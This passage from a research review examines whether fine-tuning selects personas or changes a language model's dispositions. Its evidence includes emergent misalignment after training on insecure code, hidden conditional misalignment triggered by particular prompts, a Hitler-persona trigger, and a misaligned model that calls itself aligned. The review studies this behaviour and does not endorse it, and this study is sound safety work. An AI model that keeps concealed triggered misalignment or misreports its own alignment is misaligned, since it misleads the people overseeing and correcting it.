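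The failure of the original documents counts less against persona selection than it seems to. Many were opinion posts or fan pages about fictional characters. Someone who writes a fan page about a villain usually isn't a villain, so training on that page teaches the model that the Assistant writes fan pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the Assistant's role, and that synthetic dialogues are an efficient way to indicate which persona. They can't yet tell whether the dialogue format or the wording of model-written text made the difference. Training on dialogues written by people would help settle this.

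Model-written text calls for caution because of *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass between models that share an origin, through training data that seem unrelated to the trait. Ordinary persona selection has trouble explaining this, because if nothing in human writing connects the data with the trait, pretraining can't have taught the second model to associate them.

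Shared parameters are a more natural explanation. Two models that begin as copies respond to training in similar ways, so a parameter change that makes the second model imitate the first one's outputs may also move it towards the first one's other traits. A defender of the persona view could call the first model a persona and treat its outputs as evidence of who wrote them, but the clues would then come from the second model's own parameters rather than from the characters in its pretraining text.

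Subliminal learning can't easily explain the main results on narrow training. The bad advice openly contains the harmful behaviour, and in OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiment the model learned from rewards for its own answers, so there was no other model to pass on a hidden trait. Tan and colleagues also saw early signs that an inoculation prompt describing the trait can reduce subliminal transfer, so the transfer may depend partly on how the model represents the trait.

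### Would no spread also have counted as support?

After Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model, a commenter objected that they could have explained the opposite result just as well. If training on insecure code had not caused broad misalignment, the theory's defenders could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who never learned about security, so training on it selects a careless programmer, and the lack of malice confirms the theory. The commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

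Marks replied that the training examples look malicious, not like ordinary mistakes. The commenter disagreed, saying that many poorly trained developers write similarly flawed code every day. One example gives every user of the computer full access to a file. The commenter found this harder to justify, but noted that people sometimes do it to make error messages go away. Marks estimated that about a sixth of the examples give this access when it wasn't requested. He added that the model fills in only a few lines of code each time, and that those lines always contain a vulnerability.

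Marks also argued that nobody could have interpreted a failure of the bird-name experiment as support for persona selection, because archaic bird names are obviously more typical of the 19th century than of the 21st. The commenter admitted this case was harder to reinterpret, but noted that there is so much more modern writing that some obscure online hobby could outweigh everything that survives from the 1800s.

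Some illustrative numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose the model considers three characters the Assistant might have:

| Character | Weight before training | Chance of a flaw in each answer | Weight after 1 flawed answer | Weight after 5 flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 98.9% | 0.1% | 26% | Almost 0% |
| Careless | 1% | 20% | 53% | 1% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 80% | 21% | 99% |

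After one flawed answer, carelessness is the best explanation, as the commenter says. Marks is also right that the increase is what matters, since the malicious character's weight has risen from 0.1% to 21%. After five flawed answers in a row, it hardly matters that careless people are ten times more common than malicious ones, because a careless programmer would get some answers right and a flaw in every one looks deliberate.

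After thousands of examples, this calculation puts nearly all the weight on the malicious character, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the registered questions. The malicious character might answer many questions normally. We could also explain the low rate by adding a fourth character, who sabotages code as often as the malicious one but is otherwise decent. The training data fits both equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the fourth character starts with four times the weight of the malicious one, the malicious one ends up with 20% of the total, or 2% if the fourth starts with 49 times as much.

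Nobody measured these starting weights before the experiment, so a defender could have chosen them to fit almost any rate of misalignment. The commenter's complaint is fair for insecure code. It is weaker for bird names, because it is hard to think of plausible weights that would favour a modern speaker.

### Predicting the spread before training

A better test would measure how traits go together in the base model and use the measurements to predict what training will do. The experimenter picks perhaps 20 narrow datasets, each with a matched control, and 30 traits that none of them mentions. For each dataset D with control C, and each trait T, they show the base model a few examples and calculate

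predicted shift = log-odds of T after examples from D − log-odds of T after examples from C

They publish all 600 predictions, tune a model on each dataset and each control, and compare the actual shifts with the predicted ones. They should also publish rival predictions, such as ones based on how similar the training data and test questions are in wording. Li and colleagues found that evil answers came mostly in response to prompts resembling the training data, so similarity is a serious rival predictor.

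Nadaf used the first training step to forecast how far the model's answers to each group of prompts would later shift towards misalignment, and the forecasts correlated with the outcomes at 0.77 to 0.80. Subtracting the control matters because most of that success came from identifying prompts where any training, including training on the educational version, easily changed the model's answers.

Research on inoculation has already produced one such forward prediction. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, argue that the more strongly a prompt brings out an unwanted trait before training, the better it will protect against that trait. A developer can therefore compare many prompts without training on each one. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broad misalignment in models already tuned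 as assistants, possibly because the models refused. Telling the model to play a villainous advisor worked better. Refusals could hide the associations the experimenter wants to measure, which is a good reason to measure them in the base model.

The number of examples shown to the base model also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Afonin and colleagues in which prompts containing examples of bad medical or security advice caused misalignment 2% to 17% of the time, while examples of insecure code never did. These results would have correctly predicted the effects of training on small open models, which bad advice misaligns more reliably than insecure code does, but they would have been wrong about GPT-4o. A few examples may not reveal an association that thousands would, so the experimenter should measure the shift with several different numbers of examples and extrapolate.

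The most informative datasets are those for which the explanations predict different results. For example, one could make the insecure code's author look careless by adding spelling mistakes, unfinished notes and an apology for rushing, while keeping the vulnerabilities the same. If the base model associates this author with sloppiness and not with malice, persona selection predicts that the trained model will make more arithmetic slips and check fewer facts, but won't praise dictators. If it praises them as often as a model trained on the original code does, persona selection has failed a test in which its prediction was fixed in advance.

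## Whether the other personas survive tuning

Experiments on narrow training mostly examine the persona that answers by default. Persona selection also predicts that the model can still play its other personas after tuning. For example, the model may need a longer description to play a bitter old sailor, but the sailor should then talk as he did before. If he has become polite, or gives a different opinion each time, tuning has changed the persona itself.

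A model can lose variety when nobody asks it for a character and still keep all of it when somebody does, so an experimenter has to measure its behavior in both cases.

### A narrower default

Results on advice fall somewhere in between. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify replies to people's personal problems by whether they comforted, challenged or gave practical help. Constructive comfort made up 26.9% of replies from the base model OLMo-3-7B and 74.0% after tuning. When a situation called for constructive challenge, the tuned model produced it at least once in six attempts only 7.9% of the time. Giving the model guidance taken from a human reply roughly tripled that rate, to between 21% and 24% on a matched set of 77 situations. So the tuned model could still produce some of the missing challenge when guided.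 We would need the same figure for the base model to know whether tuning had destroyed the rest.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They trained the models to prefer one side and tested them throughout training on questions they had held back. Very early in training by imitation, the models chose the trained side on nearly all of these questions. As training continued, the models became less able to argue the other side when told to, including on topics that the training had left out. Preference training and reinforcement learning had similar effects, which were stronger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker.

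If an instruction fails to bring out a persona who favours the group, that is not enough to refute persona selection. The persona may still be intact but appear only when the prompt gives stronger evidence for it. The pirate, for example, reappeared once the prompt included a page from a ship's log.

Dierking and colleagues also asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given view. On most questions where the models had failed to follow the instruction, they also failed to recognise the view. This is harder to explain by persona selection, because an individualist can still recognise a collectivist answer. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to recognise the views, which restored much of the lost ability to follow instructions and mostly preserved the new default.

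The models may have learned to pick the trained side in any multiple-choice question, whatever it asked. That would be a shallow change of disposition. It would also explain why the models kept the ability longer when they answered in their own words, and why some could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing it from a pair. With further training, though, the written answers also declined.

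### Stronger effects, unevenly

Ordinary tuning usually makes a model respond more strongly to a persona. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one attribute in a persona prompt, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured the effect on the log-odds of answer A over answer B. Across 57 attributes, the average size of the effects after tuning was 0.76 to 4.96 times the base model's, depending on the model. Most effects kept their direction.

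If tuning multiplied the effect of every attribute by the same amount, it would violate the strict form of persona selection only trivially, since each persona would hold the same views with more confidence. In OLMo-3, the multipliers differed. Training by imitation strengthened the attribute's effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender for all three question types.

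The unevenness is real but modest. When Zhou and colleagues gave each combination its own multiplier, the typical error on new questions in OLMo-3 fell from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds, or about 4%. The improvement was statistically robust only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. The unevenness also depended on the kind of training. In OLMo-3, compared with assuming no change, a single multiplier reduced the squared error by only 3% for imitation training but by 73% for the preference training that followed, although both changed the effects by about the same total amount.

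Persona selection might still explain the smaller gender effect. If a prompt mentions only the speaker's gender, the tuned model may still answer as the Assistant, who may be careful not to let gender affect an answer. If so, a description detailed enough to identify someone else should restore the effect. But in the base models, a trait had only 2% to 10% of its usual effect when it was part of a full profile, so tuned and base models would have to be compared on the same profiles.

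Tuning hurt the personas' calibration more than their accuracy. In six of eight comparisons with American survey data, the tuned model predicted different groups' answers less well than another version of the same model. Adjusting each model's overall confidence with a single number removed almost all of this disadvantage. Base models got the direction of differences between groups right 54% to 70% of the time, and tuning changed this significantly only in Llama-3.1, where it helped. The personas weren't very accurate even before tuning, but ordinary tuning doesn't seem to have made them much less accurate.

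### One hundred personas after insecure code

Training on insecure code may do more damage by harming the mechanisms a model uses to play characters and keep them apart. Costa and Vicente propose this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* and call it *persona-model collapse*. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the similar term "persona collapse" for a lack of variety among simulated people, which doesn't imply that training damaged anything.

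The experiment used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and a Qwen3.5 model, all already tuned as assistants. Each model had an original version, a version trained on insecure code and a matched control trained on secure code. Every version played 100 personas, and each persona rated 30 items from a moral values questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. This was repeated ten times, giving 30,000 ratings per version.

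Two measures come from earlier work by Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. *Susceptibility* is the spread between personas. For each question, one averages each persona's ten ratings and takes the standard deviation of the 100 averages, then takes the mean of these standard deviations over the 30 questions. If half the personas average 4 on a question and half average 2, that question contributes 1. *Robustness* measures repeatability within a persona:

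R = 1 / (average standard deviation of the ten repeated ratings)

A robustness of 10 means that a persona's repeated ratings typically differ by about 0.1.

On average, training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% and lowered robustness by 75%. The control also lowered robustness, by 60%. The values for three of the models were:

| Model | Susceptibility, original | After secure code | After insecure code | Robustness, original | After secure code | After insecure code |
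|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 14.48 | 6.70 | 4.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.68 | 9.75 | 5.56 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 20.75 | 4.68 | 2.46 |

The spread of GPT-4o's repeated ratings rose from 0.10 to 0.18 after training on secure code, the control, and to 0.33 after training on insecure code. Training on code of any kind therefore accounts for about a third of the increase, and for roughly half in the other two models in the table. It seems to account for most of the fall in robustness, but robustness is the reciprocal of the spread, which exaggerates the control's effect.

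Susceptibility separates the two kinds of training more clearly. Costa and Vicente compare it with a benchmark in which 13 of 15 models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. That range is only a rough guide, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary model, scored 1.04 and the original Qwen3-235B scored 0.90. GPT-4o's 1.68 is far above every score in the benchmark, but GPT-4.1's 1.13 is only a little above Gemini's.

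Although a good actor's characters should differ, the wider spread between personas after training on insecure code may be a sign of damage, because the ratings also became more extreme. GPT-4o used one of the two ends of the scale for 19% of its ratings before training, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Extreme answers alone don't raise susceptibility, as the secure-code control shows, because personas that all move to the same end become more alike. After training on insecure code, the personas also moved apart.

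The personas could have moved apart because tuning exaggerated their traits, or because the model no longer reproduces those traits. Correlating the 100 personas' average ratings before and after tuning would help to distinguish these explanations. If the pious grandmother still cares more about purity than the biker does, tuning has exaggerated both of them, but if the personas' order is scrambled, the model no longer keeps them separate in any useful sense.

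### Could a bad character produce the same numbers?

Suppose persona selection is right and training on insecure code raises the weight of one malicious character, who now takes over from every requested persona with probability w. If he gives an average rating of m and persona p used to average μ_p, the new average is

(1 − w) · μ_p + w · m

If a single intruder answers in place of every persona a fraction w of the time, all differences between personas are multiplied by 1 − w. With w = 0.3, GPT-4o's susceptibility would fall from 0.79 to 0.55. Repeated ratings would also become less consistent, because some would come from the persona and others from the intruder. A single intruder would therefore explain the fall in robustness but not the rise in susceptibility.

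The way Costa and Vicente sampled the ratings weakens this argument. They used a temperature of 0.1, which raises every probability to the tenth power before rescaling. A rating that was half as probable as the most probable one then appears about a thousandth as often. Because the model nearly always gives its most probable rating, an intruder could completely change some personas' ratings and leave others' unchanged, which can widen the differences between personas. The simple prediction would apply if the experiment were repeated at a temperature of 1.

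A comparison with villains gives separate evidence against a simple intruder. Costa and Vicente had three of the original models play eight toxic characters, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant, and compared the results with how the trained models answered as themselves. GPT-4o's average ratings on four of the five groups of questions were:

| GPT-4o | Care | Fairness | Authority | Purity |
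|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as itself | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.35 | 1.83 |
| Original, playing toxic characters | 0.95 | 1.00 | 4.22 | 3.17 |
| After insecure code, as itself | 4.20 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.52 |

Mixing the first two rows can't give the third. A mixture would have to give the toxic characters a weight of 0.88 to raise authority even to 4, and that would lower care to about 1.4.

But the eight villains don't cover every possibility, and a defender of persona selection can propose others. A hypocrite who claims to hold every value strongly would produce ratings like these, and so would someone who agrees with everything. The hypocrite isn't far-fetched, since Weckauff and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code described itself as aligned. Someone would still have to show that the original model could play this hypocrite, and that it would write insecure code when it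 did.

### Counting the directions between personas

Costa and Vicente also looked for damage inside Qwen3-235B. A model's activations form a long vector, and each persona puts that vector in a somewhat different place, so 100 personas form a cloud of points. The *participation ratio* estimates how many directions the cloud spreads out in. From the covariance matrix of the points, one takes the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which are the variances along the cloud's main axes, and computes

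PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If a cloud has variance 4 along each of two axes, the ratio is 8² / (16 + 16) = 2. With variances 6 and 2, it is 64/40 = 1.6. With all the variance along one axis, it is 64/64 = 1. A falling ratio means that fewer independent differences separate the personas.

Adding the same vector to every persona leaves the ratio unchanged. The average moves by that vector too, so each persona's deviation from the average stays the same, and the covariance matrix depends only on those deviations. Shrinking every deviation by the same factor doesn't change the ratio either, because the factor cancels. The distances between personas could therefore all halve without affecting the ratio.

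In the model's last layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than in the control. Averaged over all layers, the change was close to zero. The model finalizes its prediction of the next token in the last layer, so the fall may partly reflect more uniform answers. If the model had lost its personas more thoroughly, the ratio would probably have fallen in the earlier layers too.

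Narrow training can harm a model's personas in two ways. *Persona corruption* makes every character behave worse, including the sailor and the pious grandmother. *Role miscasting* leaves the characters unchanged but makes the model adopt a bad one in more situations. In the mixture notation, corruption changes p(y | x, z) and miscasting changes p(z | x), so only miscasting is compatible with strict persona selection. The participation ratio would miss corruption that pushed every persona the same distance in the same direction.

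A preliminary forum analysis of several open models found a shift of roughly this kind. After narrow training, the personas' activations moved mostly along one shared direction. A control that stayed aligned also shifted, so the shift alone isn't a sign of corruption. The Assistant persona moved further than the typical character, especially in the more misaligned models, which fits miscasting. How badly a model behaved by default also didn't significantly predict how badly its other characters behaved, whereas general corruption should have made both worse. However, each family had only three to five trained models, and asking for a character changes the prompt as well as the speaker. The participation ratio rose in every trained model in the analysis, including the controls, whereas it fell in Qwen3-235B.

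### Forgotten characters, bad acting or general damage

A tuned model may retain the sailor persona and still fail to stay in character. This would count against strict persona selection, even though the model would have lost only its skill at playing the sailor. The recognition questions that Dierking and colleagues used could distinguish this from a loss of the persona itself. If a model can pick the sailor's reply from a pair but doesn't write one like it, the persona has probably survived tuning.

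Training with no moral content can weaken a model's ability to play other personas. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh et al., 2026) trained copies of one model on mathematics and scored their consistency in role-play. The score was 3.19 before this training. It fell to 3.06 in the copy trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and to 2.53 in the copy trained to imitate written solutions. It rose to 3.41 when the prompt assigned a random persona to each problem during reinforcement learning.

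Oh and colleagues offer a simplified model of why role-play declines, in which rewarding correct answers is a kind of selection. Training multiplies the weight of a speaking style by 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ, where μ is the chance of a correct answer in that style and β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If e^(1/β) is 100, the weight of a style that is right 90% of the time is multiplied by about 90, and that of a style that is right 10% of the time by about 11. If these are the styles of an expert and a kindergartener, the kindergartener's would become about eight times less likely relative to the expert's, but the style itself would not change. The decline in role-play could then be persona selection after all, in which case a stronger prompt should reverse it.

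General damage to the model is a more serious alternative explanation for the results on insecure code. Costa and Vicente left DeepSeek-V3.1 out of their main analysis because of it. The model's robustness fell by about 35% after tuning on either kind of code, and its answers to open questions became much less coherent even in the control. After tuning on insecure code, 75% of its ratings were 5, compared with 32% originally, and its susceptibility rose only from 0.79 to 0.88. They point out that susceptibility shrinks when nearly all the answers are the same. Damage can therefore raise or lower susceptibility, and a theory in which both count as collapse is hard to refute. The exclusion also affects the paper's headline result. An earlier version, which included DeepSeek as one of four models, reported an average rise of 55%.

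Training GPT-4.1 on secure code, the control, made its hundred personas nearly unanimous on questions about care and fairness. Their spread fell from 0.60 to 0.16 on care and from 0.61 to 0.14 on fairness. Any claim about insecure code therefore has to rest on the difference from this control, but each condition had only one training run. The error margins for the participation ratio come from resampling the personas, so they don't measure how much a second run would differ. Without several runs per condition, the 7-point difference in Qwen3-235B could be ordinary variation.

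Costa and Vicente think selection and collapse could happen together, with training raising the weight of dark characters while also damaging the model's ability to keep characters apart. They propose training a model on the harmful data while preserving its persona repertoire. If the model still became broadly misaligned, the damage would be a side effect, and selection would be a better explanation of the misalignment. If it stayed aligned, the damage might be part of the cause. That second result would need another control, because the examples used to keep a hundred characters intact would also train the model on mostly decent behaviour. A model given the same amount of ordinary assistant dialogue might stay aligned too.

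## Observing the tuned model out of character

When the model plays a sailor in the Assistant's turn, the result may only be the Assistant persona's idea of a sailor. A better test is to have the model write text that isn't the Assistant's. Researchers use "out of character" for several quite different settings, and the two hypotheses' predictions differ in some of them.

| Setting | Persona selection predicts | Disposition change predicts |
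|---|---|---|
| Plain text without the chat template | Text like the base model's, once it is clear who is writing | Some tuned habits remain, whoever is writing |
| The user's turn, inside the template | The user writes much as in the base model | The user's words also show tuned habits |
| An assigned role | With enough detail, the role behaves as it did before tuning | The role keeps some tuned habits |
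| An instruction to drop a role | The model returns to its most probable persona | The model returns to its general habits |

Having the model write the user's turn is especially useful because it keeps the chat template but changes the speaker. If a habit appears in the user's turn but not in plain text, the habit probably depends on the format. Telling the model to drop a role is the least useful test, since both hypotheses predict that the model will return to its default behaviour.

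### Text without the template

Marks and colleagues report that tuned Claude models usually write like base models without the chat template. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line request for a poem about cats, with no chat formatting. The model continued the line as if it were part of a file from Jupyter, a program for writing and running code. If tuning had given the model a general disposition to fulfil requests, we would expect it to write a poem.

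The template doesn't guarantee that the Assistant will answer, either. When the user's whole message was "{prompt}", Claude Opus 4.5 replied with Python code for calling a language model. Programmers use that placeholder in such code, so the model apparently treated the conversation as part of a script.

Dangerous text is an exception. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, again with no dialogue around it. The model changed the subject every time, although someone writing such a list would have no reason to. Tuning may have added something like a filter that blocks certain topics regardless of the speaker. Marks and colleagues think a model with a filter could still be mostly a simulator of characters, but a filter would contradict the strict form of persona selection, because the list's author would no longer write what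 he would have written before tuning.

Testers should also give the same text to the base model. Developers may remove instructions of this kind from the pretraining data. If so, the base model might change the subject too.

### A coin flip in the user's turn

In another experiment, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message. The user offers the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program that optimises the poisoning of a city's water supply. The user flips the coin, and the text stops just before the result.

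Anthropic had already measured which tasks the model tends to choose. The dice problem was among the most preferred and the poisoning program among the least. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

Marks and colleagues paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and assigned each pair to heads and tails in both orders, which gave 50 inputs. When only the probabilities of heads and tails were counted, the tuned model strongly favoured whichever side led to the preferred task, while the base model usually stayed near 50%. Swapping the sides rules out a simple bias towards heads, and the base model's result suggests that the effect came from tuning. However, the 50 inputs reuse ten tasks in a single scenario, so they don't show how widely the effect applies.

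Mode collapse alone is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the base model gave the preferred outcome a probability of 52%, and tuning exaggerated every such small preference. The base model's log-odds would be 0.08, while odds of 88 to 1 correspond to log-odds of 4.48, so tuning would have to multiply the log-odds by 56.

Marks and colleagues discuss several other explanations. The model itself may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's. It may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like. Or the effect may be *persona leakage*, in which the Assistant's traits appear in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

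Persona leakage could mean that the model still gives the Assistant persona some weight when it writes the user's turn. It could also mean that every persona, including the user, has acquired some of the Assistant's traits, which would be a change in the model's dispositions.

To explain the 88-to-1 split, a change in the personas' weights would have to be very large. If the Assistant persona always wrote the preferred outcome and every other persona wrote it half the time, the Assistant would need a weight of about 98%. The rest of the user's message should then sound like the Assistant too. An experimenter could check this by letting the model finish the message.

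The result of a coin flip isn't anybody's choice, though, so the experiment may not be measuring a preference. Most conversations in the tuning data may involve harmless tasks, and the model may just have learned that conversations usually continue with a harmless task. To test this, the experimenter could pair two harmless tasks, one of which the model chooses much more often. They could also have the coin decide which task somebody did years ago, so that no conversation about it follows.

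### Variety without the template

If the Assistant persona causes mode collapse, variety should return when the text no longer suggests that the Assistant is speaking. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five tuned models' answers to the same instructions with the full chat template and with no formatting. It measured variety by the average distance in meaning between answers, or by the spread of topics, places or book titles the answers mentioned. Removing the formatting increased variety in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For short stories written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average distance doubled from 0.19 to 0.38.

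Another test used a fake template, which kept the layout of a chat but replaced its markers with meaningless ones. This restored little of the variety. Plain labels for the user and the assistant restored more, and the bare instruction restored the most. Persona selection explains this well, since anything laid out as a chat with an assistant is evidence that an assistant is speaking. But a habit learned in one format could also carry over to similar ones.

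Some of the extra variety may come from the model no longer doing what it was asked. Yun and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same data with and without a template and tested the results on standard benchmarks:

| Llama-3.2-3B | Following instructions | School maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.0% | 26.2% | 54.1% |
| Tuned and tested with the template | 30.9% | 39.4% | 48.7% |
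| Tuned with the template, tested without it | 16.5% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| Tuned and tested without the template | 31.4% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

When the model tuned with the template was tested without it, it scored slightly below the base model on instruction following and maths. Much of its gains therefore depended on the template, as we would expect if tuning mainly changed which speaker the model predicts under the Assistant label. Its general knowledge score was lower than the base model's both with and without the template, so tuning also had an effect that didn't depend on the template.

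The model in the last row followed instructions as well as the one that used the template, but its answers to factual questions were more varied (0.72 compared with 0.50). Failure to follow instructions therefore can't explain all the extra variety. Its short stories were only slightly more varied (0.40 compared with 0.36), and its book recommendations were less varied.

Asking for creativity inside the template worked less reliably. In a separate comparison of short stories, this request raised the distance only from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the template raised it to 0.38. Measuring how much of the lost variety had returned would also require giving the base model the same bare instructions.

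### Changing the request instead of the speaker

A tuned model's answers can also become more varied again while it is still speaking as the Assistant. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for five answers at once, with a probability for each. They measured how much poems differed in meaning at several stages of tuning the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu-3. The base model scored 45.4%. When asked for one poem at a time, the tuned model scored 20.8% after training by imitation and 10.8% after preference training. When asked for five poems with probabilities, it scored about 30% at both stages, roughly two thirds of the base model's score.

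The loss is much larger than the one Liu found in a smaller Tulu-3 model, but Liu measured differences in wording, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of mode collapse to raters who prefer typical text. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the answer a base model considered more probable tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. They write the reward as

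r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log p(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. With the KL penalty from earlier, the best possible distribution is then

q*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α/β is 5, γ is 6. If one of two equally good jokes was twice as probable as the other before tuning, it becomes 2⁶, or 64, times as probable after tuning. A preference for typical answers, like the raters' preference for short ones, changes what each persona would say, so it violates the strict form of persona selection.

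It also suggests why a different request helps. The most typical reply to a request for one coffee joke is a single popular joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five is a list of different ones. The tuned model can still produce the other jokes. This is also compatible with persona selection, because a comic who usually tells the scarecrow joke may be able to tell others if asked.

The recovered variety may be less like the base model's than it appears. A model writing a list has its earlier jokes in context and can avoid repeating them, whereas separate samples from a base model vary without access to one another. Comparing only the first joke in each of many lists easily checks for this. If that joke is nearly always about the scarecrow, the tuned model still has its habit of repeating one joke.

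*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives some evidence that asking for a list matters more than asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them within 100 answers when asked to list them all, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

### Telling a trained character to stop

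In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trained character survives an instruction to drop it. They used their method to train three models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on each of 11 personas, such as a sarcastic assistant and a poetic one. They then gave each trained model 500 prompts, adding one of eight instructions to stop acting. One instruction was to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to the model's real identity. They used a separate classifier to predict the persona from each reply.

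Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Activation steering maintained the persona much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but worked poorly in Qwen. The trained characters were the easiest to recognise on average.

In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The classifier's scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, were 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without the final stage of training, which used the model's self-descriptions and conversations with itself, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

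Maiya and colleagues take these results as evidence that the training changed the character more deeply than role-play does. But a change in the model's prior over characters would have the same effect. The system prompt is the only evidence for the prompted character, and the instruction to stop acting cancels it. Training makes the sarcastic assistant the model's default, so a sarcastic reply follows the user's instruction to answer as its real identity.

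The follow-up test could distinguish the hypotheses better if the experimenter began with 1, 2, 4 or 8 replies in the original assistant's voice and measured how quickly the sarcastic character becomes less likely. If training changed only the prior, each reply should shift the log-odds of that character as much as it would in the original model. The experimenter could also have the trained model write a scene in which a kind nurse comforts a patient. If the nurse is sarcastic too, the trait has spread beyond the character that training was meant to change.

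### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

Whether a misaligned model appears repaired may also depend on the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to code, sometimes with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

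When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned with the coding instruction. Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

A topic can have a similar effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless and without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was on a road trip.

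Further training on good examples worked better than mixing. After training on 10,000 good examples, a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding instruction. That is about ten of 2,400 answers, mostly to two of the eight questions, so it is much weaker evidence of hidden misalignment than the results from mixtures.

Under persona selection, a request for a Python string leads the model to take on the character of the malicious programmer from the training data and answer every question as that character would. The breadth of the misbehaviour supports this, since the coding instruction led to extreme views and harmful advice, not just bad code. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models may learn "conditional personas".

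Disposition change can also explain them, if training taught the model a general harmful tendency along with a trigger for it. The researchers propose that training reduces the model's errors partly by changing its overall behaviour and partly by teaching it tendencies that apply only in certain contexts. Mixing in good data removes the overall change but not necessarily the context-specific tendencies.

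The strict form of persona selection makes a more specific prediction about the original GPT-4o. In the tuned model, the odds of a misaligned answer were at least 70 times higher with the coding instruction, which asks for a Python string, than without it. If only the malicious persona gives such answers, and training shifted its log-odds by the same amount for every prompt, then the instruction must already have raised the odds of that persona about 70-fold in the original model. The original model almost never gives a misaligned answer, so sampling won't reveal this. The experimenter would have to write some misaligned answers and compare their probabilities in the original model under the two prompts.

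Some of the triggers make that explanation seem unlikely. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They excluded one model on which this inoculation had failed. The others called themselves Hitler nearly every time with the training prompt, but almost never without a system prompt, even when the question used the unusual answer format from the training data.

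An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led the models to answer as Hitler at a substantial rate. If the models were inferring who was speaking, that instruction should have made Hitler less likely. They seem to have responded to words that the instruction shares with the inoculation prompt, which looks more like a learned trigger than an inference about character. However, the results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced a trigger that worked only in wordings very close to the original.

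Even ordinary data may create a trigger. In a small project posted on a forum, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave no misaligned answers before it was trained on 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterwards, 5.0% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt contained the sentence that identifies the model as Qwen, and 2.1% when it didn't. The software had added that sentence to every training example by default. A blank system prompt is therefore not always neutral, because the software may fill it in.

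### Controls for tests out of character

The most basic control is to give the base model exactly the same text as the tuned model. For a test in the user's turn, that means testing both models on a conversation with plain labels, then testing the tuned model again with its template. Otherwise, a difference between the models may come from template markers that the base model was not trained on.

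The tuned model should also write as several unrelated speakers, because any one of them might happen to share the Assistant's tastes. A maths teacher, for example, might welcome the dice problem anyway. The speakers could include a poet, a sports reporter and a farmer from the 1920s, and the test should be repeated for each with increasing amounts of text to establish who is writing.

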